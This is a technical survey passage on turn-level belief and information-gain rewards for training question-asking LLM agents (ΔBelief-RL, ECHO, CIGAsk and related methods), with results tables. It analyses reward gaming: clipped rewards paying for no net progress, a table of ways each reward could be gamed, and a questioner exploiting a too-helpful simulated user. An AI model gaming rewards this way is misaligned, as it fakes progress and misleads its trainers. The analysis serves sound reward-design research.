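ΔBelief-RL rewards rises in belief but sets the reward for any fall to zero, so rises and falls no longer cancel. Suppose the cause is A, and the agent asks "A or B?" twice, hearing a false no and then a yes. The exact belief in A goes from 0.4 to 0.118 and back to 0.4, so log b(A) changes by −1.22 and then +1.22, which sum to zero. Because the fall counts as zero, the agent receives a total reward of 1.22 nats for no net progress. In general, the total reward equals the net change in log b(A) plus the combined size of all the falls.

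This is an illustration, not a failure researchers observed in training. The agent cannot make the answerer err, but clipping can make questions with less reliable answers more attractive. Suppose the answerer is right only 75% of the time about questions that name two causes, and 90% of the time about the others. "B or C?" then has a smaller information gain than "D?" (0.189 bits against 0.211), but with clipped rewards it earns more on average (0.30 nats against 0.22), because the agent no longer loses reward when the answer is false.

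If the answerer never errs, clipping makes no difference to an agent that reasons exactly. A true answer can rule out other causes but not the real one, so b(s\*) never falls. In a game such as Twenty Questions, where most answers are correct, a fall in b(s\*) usually means that the agent has misread the evidence, so clipping removes a penalty for poor belief tracking.

### ΔBelief-RL: scoring the agent's own belief

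Auzina and colleagues use this reward to train Qwen3 models on Twenty Questions. After each reply, the training program adds a prompt beginning "Is the secret" and reads the probability the model gives to the secret word as the continuation. Calculating this takes little computation and requires no second network, but the program must know the secret. The reward at turn t is

rₜ = outcome + λ max(log bₜ(s\*) − log bₜ₋₁(s\*), 0) + penalties

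Every turn receives the outcome term, which is 2 for a win and 0 for a loss. The penalties discourage long games (0.05), repeated questions (1) and invalid messages (5). The method then compares each turn's reward with the rewards at the same turn in other rollouts for the same secret, in groups of 16. A question therefore gets credit for its immediate effect on the belief and for the final result, but not for the rises in belief that follow later questions, so the agent learns to be greedy on the belief part of the reward.

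#### How good is the measurement?

Auzina and colleagues first checked the measurement on games played by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen3's belief in the secret rose on average, and rose more in games that DeepSeek won. They also had Qwen3 write eight questions at every turn, obtained an answer to each, and kept the question that raised the belief most. This improved success for all the models tested.

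The test with eight questions overstates how well the reward identifies good questions, because the test uses the secret to choose among the questions. If the router's cause is D, a yes to "D?" raises log b(D) by 1.61, while a correct answer to "B or C?" raises it by only 0.59. A program that knows the cause would therefore choose "D?", which is a poor question for an agent that doesn't know it. Training on many different secrets corrects for this, because "D?" gets little reward when the cause is something else.

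The measured changes in log b(s\*) ranged from about −22 to 24. Twenty answers that each halve the possibilities give only 13.9 nats in total, so a change of 22 in one turn probably reflects the wording of the conversation as well as the evidence. This may be why clipping helped. When Auzina and colleagues kept the negative changes, large falls could outweigh the final reward and training went worse. Squeezing all the changes into a fixed range also worked less well than clipping.

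The weight λ matters for the same reason. Training worked best at 0.1 and was also stable at 0.05, but it collapsed at 0.5 and above. At 0.5, a rise of 4 nats gives the same reward as winning the game, while at 0.1 the rise must be 20 nats.

#### Results on Twenty Questions and other tasks

The agents had up to 20 questions to find each of 433 secret words and did not see a list of candidates. Before reinforcement learning, Auzina and colleagues trained both models on examples of good questions. These are the success rates:

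| Training | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 9.97% | 13.34% |
| Examples, then trajectory-level GRPO | 16.54% | 24.36% |
| Examples, then ΔBelief-RL | 24.80% | 33.72% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than a hundred times larger, scored 14.35% without training on the game. ΔBelief-RL also reduced repeated questions faster than GRPO did. When the limit rose from 20 questions to 50, the 4-billion-parameter model's lead over its GRPO counterpart grew from 9 points to 26.

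ΔBelief-RL differs from GRPO both in adding the belief reward and in calculating a separate advantage for each turn, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the reward. The measured beliefs only partly support the proposed mechanism. They rose faster in the 4-billion-parameter model trained with ΔBelief-RL than in its GRPO counterpart. There was no visible difference between the 1.7-billion-parameter models, even though success rose by 8 points there too.

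The trained agents still waste questions. In one game, the secret was "honeycrisp", and an answer established that it was an apple, a pear or an orange. The larger model's next four questions were about bananas, grapes, stone fruit and tropical fruit, all of which this answer had ruled out. It found the word on its nineteenth question.

The training carried over to tasks the agents had not practised. The 4-billion-parameter ΔBelief-RL model beat its GRPO counterpart by 12.6 points at guessing a person's home city, 28.5 points at solving murder mysteries and 11.1 points at customer service. In one customer-service case, a car vibrated when idling. The ΔBelief-RL agent asked about the oil, ignition and fuel system and found the worn engine mount on its tenth question. The GRPO agent spent most of its questions guessing the model of the car, while the simulated customer kept changing the answer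 between Honda and Toyota.

All these tasks have a definite answer that can be scored. Auzina and colleagues note that the reward could be less suitable for tasks with several acceptable answers, because it pushes the agent towards a single reference answer.

### ECHO: scoring a belief that a program computes

*ECHO* studies whether crediting each turn separately helps when the reward stays the same. It describes its tasks as Epistemic Decision Processes, which consist of a hidden variable, a prior over its values, actions, observations, an observation model, a utility for each turn and a limit on the number of turns. This is a POMDP with a fixed latent state and an extra reward for useful evidence. The paper presents this formulation as a way to focus on credit for information, not as a more general model.

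#### The theorem

One of the two parts of the paper's main theorem concerns agents that ignore what they have learned and choose their actions from other facts, such as the turn number. The proof constructs a task with a hidden string of d binary digits. The agent's first action can reveal the first digit, and the task then reveals each further digit only if the agent's action matches the digit it has just seen. An agent that uses the replies always succeeds, while one that knows only the turn number has to guess and succeeds with probability at most 2¹⁻ᵈ, which is about 0.2% for ten digits.

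The result shows how much an agent can lose by ignoring the answers, but it does not show which training method teaches an agent to use them. A language model that rereads the transcript also has all the information it needs to solve this task, as would an agent that remembered only the latest reply.

The other part concerns credit. Suppose a training method sees only the total reward of an episode, G, and uses it to estimate the advantage A of one decision. The smallest possible mean squared error is

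E[ Var(A | G) ]

the variation in advantage that remains among episodes with the same total. In the router, an agent that chooses equally between "B or C?" and "D?" and uses the answer correctly has advantages of +0.09 and −0.09. It can succeed or fail after either question, so knowing the result removes only about 3% of the variance in the advantage.

This error is large for any single rollout, but a policy gradient requires only the right average for each action, which the total reward minus a fixed baseline provides. (Separately, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much weight each task gets.) The problem with whole-episode rewards is therefore variance. The theorem shows that learning from them may take many rollouts, not that they lead to the wrong policy.

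#### The Clue Selector Game

ECHO gives a turn its own reward and normalises it against the rewards at the same turn in other rollouts of the same task. The paper tests it on a game in which the agent has ten turns to find a secret number. Training uses numbers from 1 to 100, and the test can include numbers up to 200. At each turn, the agent chooses one of five clue-holders, each of which answers only about certain properties, such as whether the number is even or which range it falls in. GPT-4o-mini generates the clue-holders' answers.

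The main part of the reward is the fraction of remaining candidates that the answer eliminates. If 100 candidates are left and the agent learns that the number is even, it earns 0.5. When answers are correct, a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes for a fraction p of the candidates earns 2p(1 − p) on average. Both this average and information gain increase as p approaches 1/2, so they rank yes-or-no questions in the same order.

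Both versions of reinforcement learning start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and use the same game and rewards. They differ only in how they calculate the advantage. The GRPO version adds up all the rewards in an episode and gives every turn the same credit.

| Agent | Finds the number | New questions that eliminate nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.0% | 38.6% |
| GRPO on total reward | 14.7% | 39.2% |
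| ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, untrained on the game | 43.1% | 25.4% |
| Program that knows the secret and picks the best question | 86.2% | 29.6% |

ECHO's lead over GRPO is far larger than the variation between its three training runs, and is the clearest evidence in this section that separate credit for each turn helps. The game isolates action selection unusually well because the prompt lists the remaining candidates, so the agent does not have to track its belief. We therefore cannot tell from this result whether this kind of credit would help an agent that loses track of the answers.

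The comparison also omits an intermediate option, which is to credit each turn with the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards. GRPO on the total reward credits a question for candidates that earlier questions eliminated, which adds noise and no information. The intermediate option would remove this noise and still credit a question for making later ones more useful. ECHO removes both the earlier and the later rewards, so its lead may come partly from removing the earlier ones, which the intermediate option would also do.

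Comparing rewards at the same turn is only approximately fair, as the paper acknowledges, because the agent's beliefs can differ greatly between rollouts. At turn 5, one agent may have 40 candidates left and another only two. The reward is the fraction of candidates eliminated, so each can earn 0.5 by halving its list, but the agent with 40 can also earn 0.975 with a lucky guess.

The paper's other test, CRAFT, is a building game in which three partners each see one side of a target structure and instruct the agent. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ECHO completed more structures in this game than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Sonnet 5. But the main reward in CRAFT is progress on the structure, so the result supports turn-level credit in general rather than rewarding changes in belief.

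### CIGAsk: scoring the belief of a frozen model

Most conversations have no program that can list the remaining candidates. Li and colleagues use a frozen copy of the language model instead. When their agent asks about an ambiguous request, the training program calculates

gain = log P(y\* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y\* | conversation without the reply)

where y\* is the correct final answer and P is the frozen model's probability. If the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or 1.39 nats.

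Both terms in CIGAsk's comparison include the agent's question, and only the reply differs. The wording of a question can itself raise the probability of an answer, and this comparison removes most of that effect. For example, an agent that asks "Did you mean 73,260?" has put the correct figure in the conversation before the user replies. ΔBelief-RL compares the belief before the question with the belief after the reply, so it could reward the agent for mentioning the figure.

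The method limits each gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats. A misleading reply can therefore reduce the agent's reward, but by less than an equally helpful reply would increase it. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 after one reply and falls back to 0.2 after the next, the limited gains add up to 0.89 nats, compared with 1.39 if all falls counted as zero.

#### The bonus for asking at the right time

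The gain rewards useful questions but does not penalise an agent for failing to ask. It also gives little help to an agent that rarely asks, because the method normalises the non-zero gains within each group of five rollouts. If only one question in the group has a non-zero gain, that gain equals the average and earns no extra credit. After its initial training on examples, the agent never asked questions.

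Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus at the end of each rollout, based on labels that say whether the request was ambiguous:

| Request | Agent asked | Agent did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

They call this an asymmetric bonus because the agent gets nothing for answering a clear request directly. GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, and every rollout in a group has the same request, so only the difference within each row matters. That difference is 0.6 for ambiguous requests and 0.3 for clear ones. Before normalisation, the asymmetry makes the effective penalty for asking an unnecessary question half the penalty for failing to ask a necessary one. A bonus of +0.3 for answering a clear request directly would have made the two penalties equal.

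#### What each part contributes

The main experiments use PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter agent, where F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer:

| Version | F1, all requests | F1 after asking | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
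| Without the gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Gain scored by the current policy | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

The bonus clearly determines how often the agent asks. The effect of the gain on answer quality is less certain, because each result comes from a single training run and small changes to the settings had large effects. With bonuses of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the F1 scores were 0.736, 0.702, 0.795 and 0.703. The score was lower with a bonus of 0.1 than with none, which suggests that differences of five points may be due to chance. The evidence that the gain helps is stronger for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose F1 after asking fell to near zero without it.

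The agent still asks many unnecessary questions. About 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly three in five of the requests it asks about are clear. The problem depends on the base model. With Gemma-2-9B, the same method asked questions for 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

When the current policy scored its own gains (last row of the table), F1 was much lower than with the frozen model, and lower than with no gain at all. Li and colleagues argue that the reward drifts when the policy being trained is also the scorer. ΔBelief-RL also scores beliefs with the current policy and still improved on ordinary GRPO, so the problem does not arise in every task. Auzina and colleagues got worse results when they used a lagged copy of the policy as a reference, but that version also allowed large negative rewards, so their test doesn't show whether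 the lagged copy was the cause.

Freezing the scorer also has a drawback, because a question then earns a reward only if the frozen model can use the reply, however much the agent has improved since training began.

### Other rewards for single turns

Several other methods reward single turns. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURIO, in which a separate model of the user estimates traits the agent does not know, such as whether a student prefers stories or hands-on activities. The agent earns a reward when the conversation makes this estimate more accurate.

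Li and colleagues compare their method with two others that compute rewards from the policy being trained. IGPO, designed for search agents, rewards increases in the probability the policy assigns to the correct answer. InfoPO gives a reward when a user's reply changes the agent's next action.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a separate questioner that can interrupt a customer-service agent after a tool call. The reward is the increase in the average log-probability per token that the questioner assigns to the customer's true goal. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the agent a small penalty whenever it receives an observation it has already seen in the same episode, rather than scoring a belief.

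The last column below lists ways in which each reward could be gamed in principle.

| Method | Whose belief counts | True answer needed in training? | How an agent could game the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURIO | A separate user model's | Yes, the user's true traits | Lead the user into phrases that the user model links to a trait |
| IGPO | The training policy's | Yes | Bring up text that makes the answer's wording more probable without supporting it |
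| InfoPO | None directly; it compares the policy's action probabilities | No | Ask questions whose replies change the next action, even for the worse |
| Uncertainty-Aware Clarification | The questioner's own | Yes, the customer's goal | Ask vague questions of a simulated user who reveals everything |
| Productive State-Space Exploration | None | No | Make trivial changes that produce differently worded observations |

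Deng and colleagues encountered the problem in the fourth row. When the simulated customer was too helpful, the questioner tended to earn high rewards without learning to ask specific questions. They therefore trained it with a stricter customer who reveals a fact only in reply to a specific, relevant question.

Their results also show how hard it can be to tell which part of a reward matters. With a 1.7-billion-parameter questioner, the agent completed an average of 17.8% of retail and airline tasks, compared with 15.4% without a questioner. When they rewarded only the probability of the goal after the reply, without subtracting the probability before the question, the agent completed 12.8%. They treat this as evidence for rewarding the change in probability. In their formulas, however, the earlier probability is the same for every question in a group, so subtracting the group's average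 reward removes it, and the two versions should train in the same way. The difference, about three or four tasks in each domain, must come from chance or from a detail that the formulas leave out.

Dupty and colleagues isolated the effect of their simpler penalty by training two agents that differed only in whether they received it. Both trained for 100 steps on household tasks in simulated homes. In homes the agents had seen in training, the penalty reduced the share of steps that produced a repeated observation from 59.3% to 37.0%. In unfamiliar homes, the penalised agent found the object it needed in 85.9% of episodes, compared with 64.8% for the other agent.

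The penalty suits a home where a failed action always produces the same message, but it would need changes to suit the router. The only possible observations there are "yes" and "no", so by the third question the agent must receive an answer it has already heard, and would be penalised however good the question was. Comparing question-answer pairs would fix this, but the agent would still be penalised for repeating "Is it A?" and getting the same reply, even when the repeat is useful.
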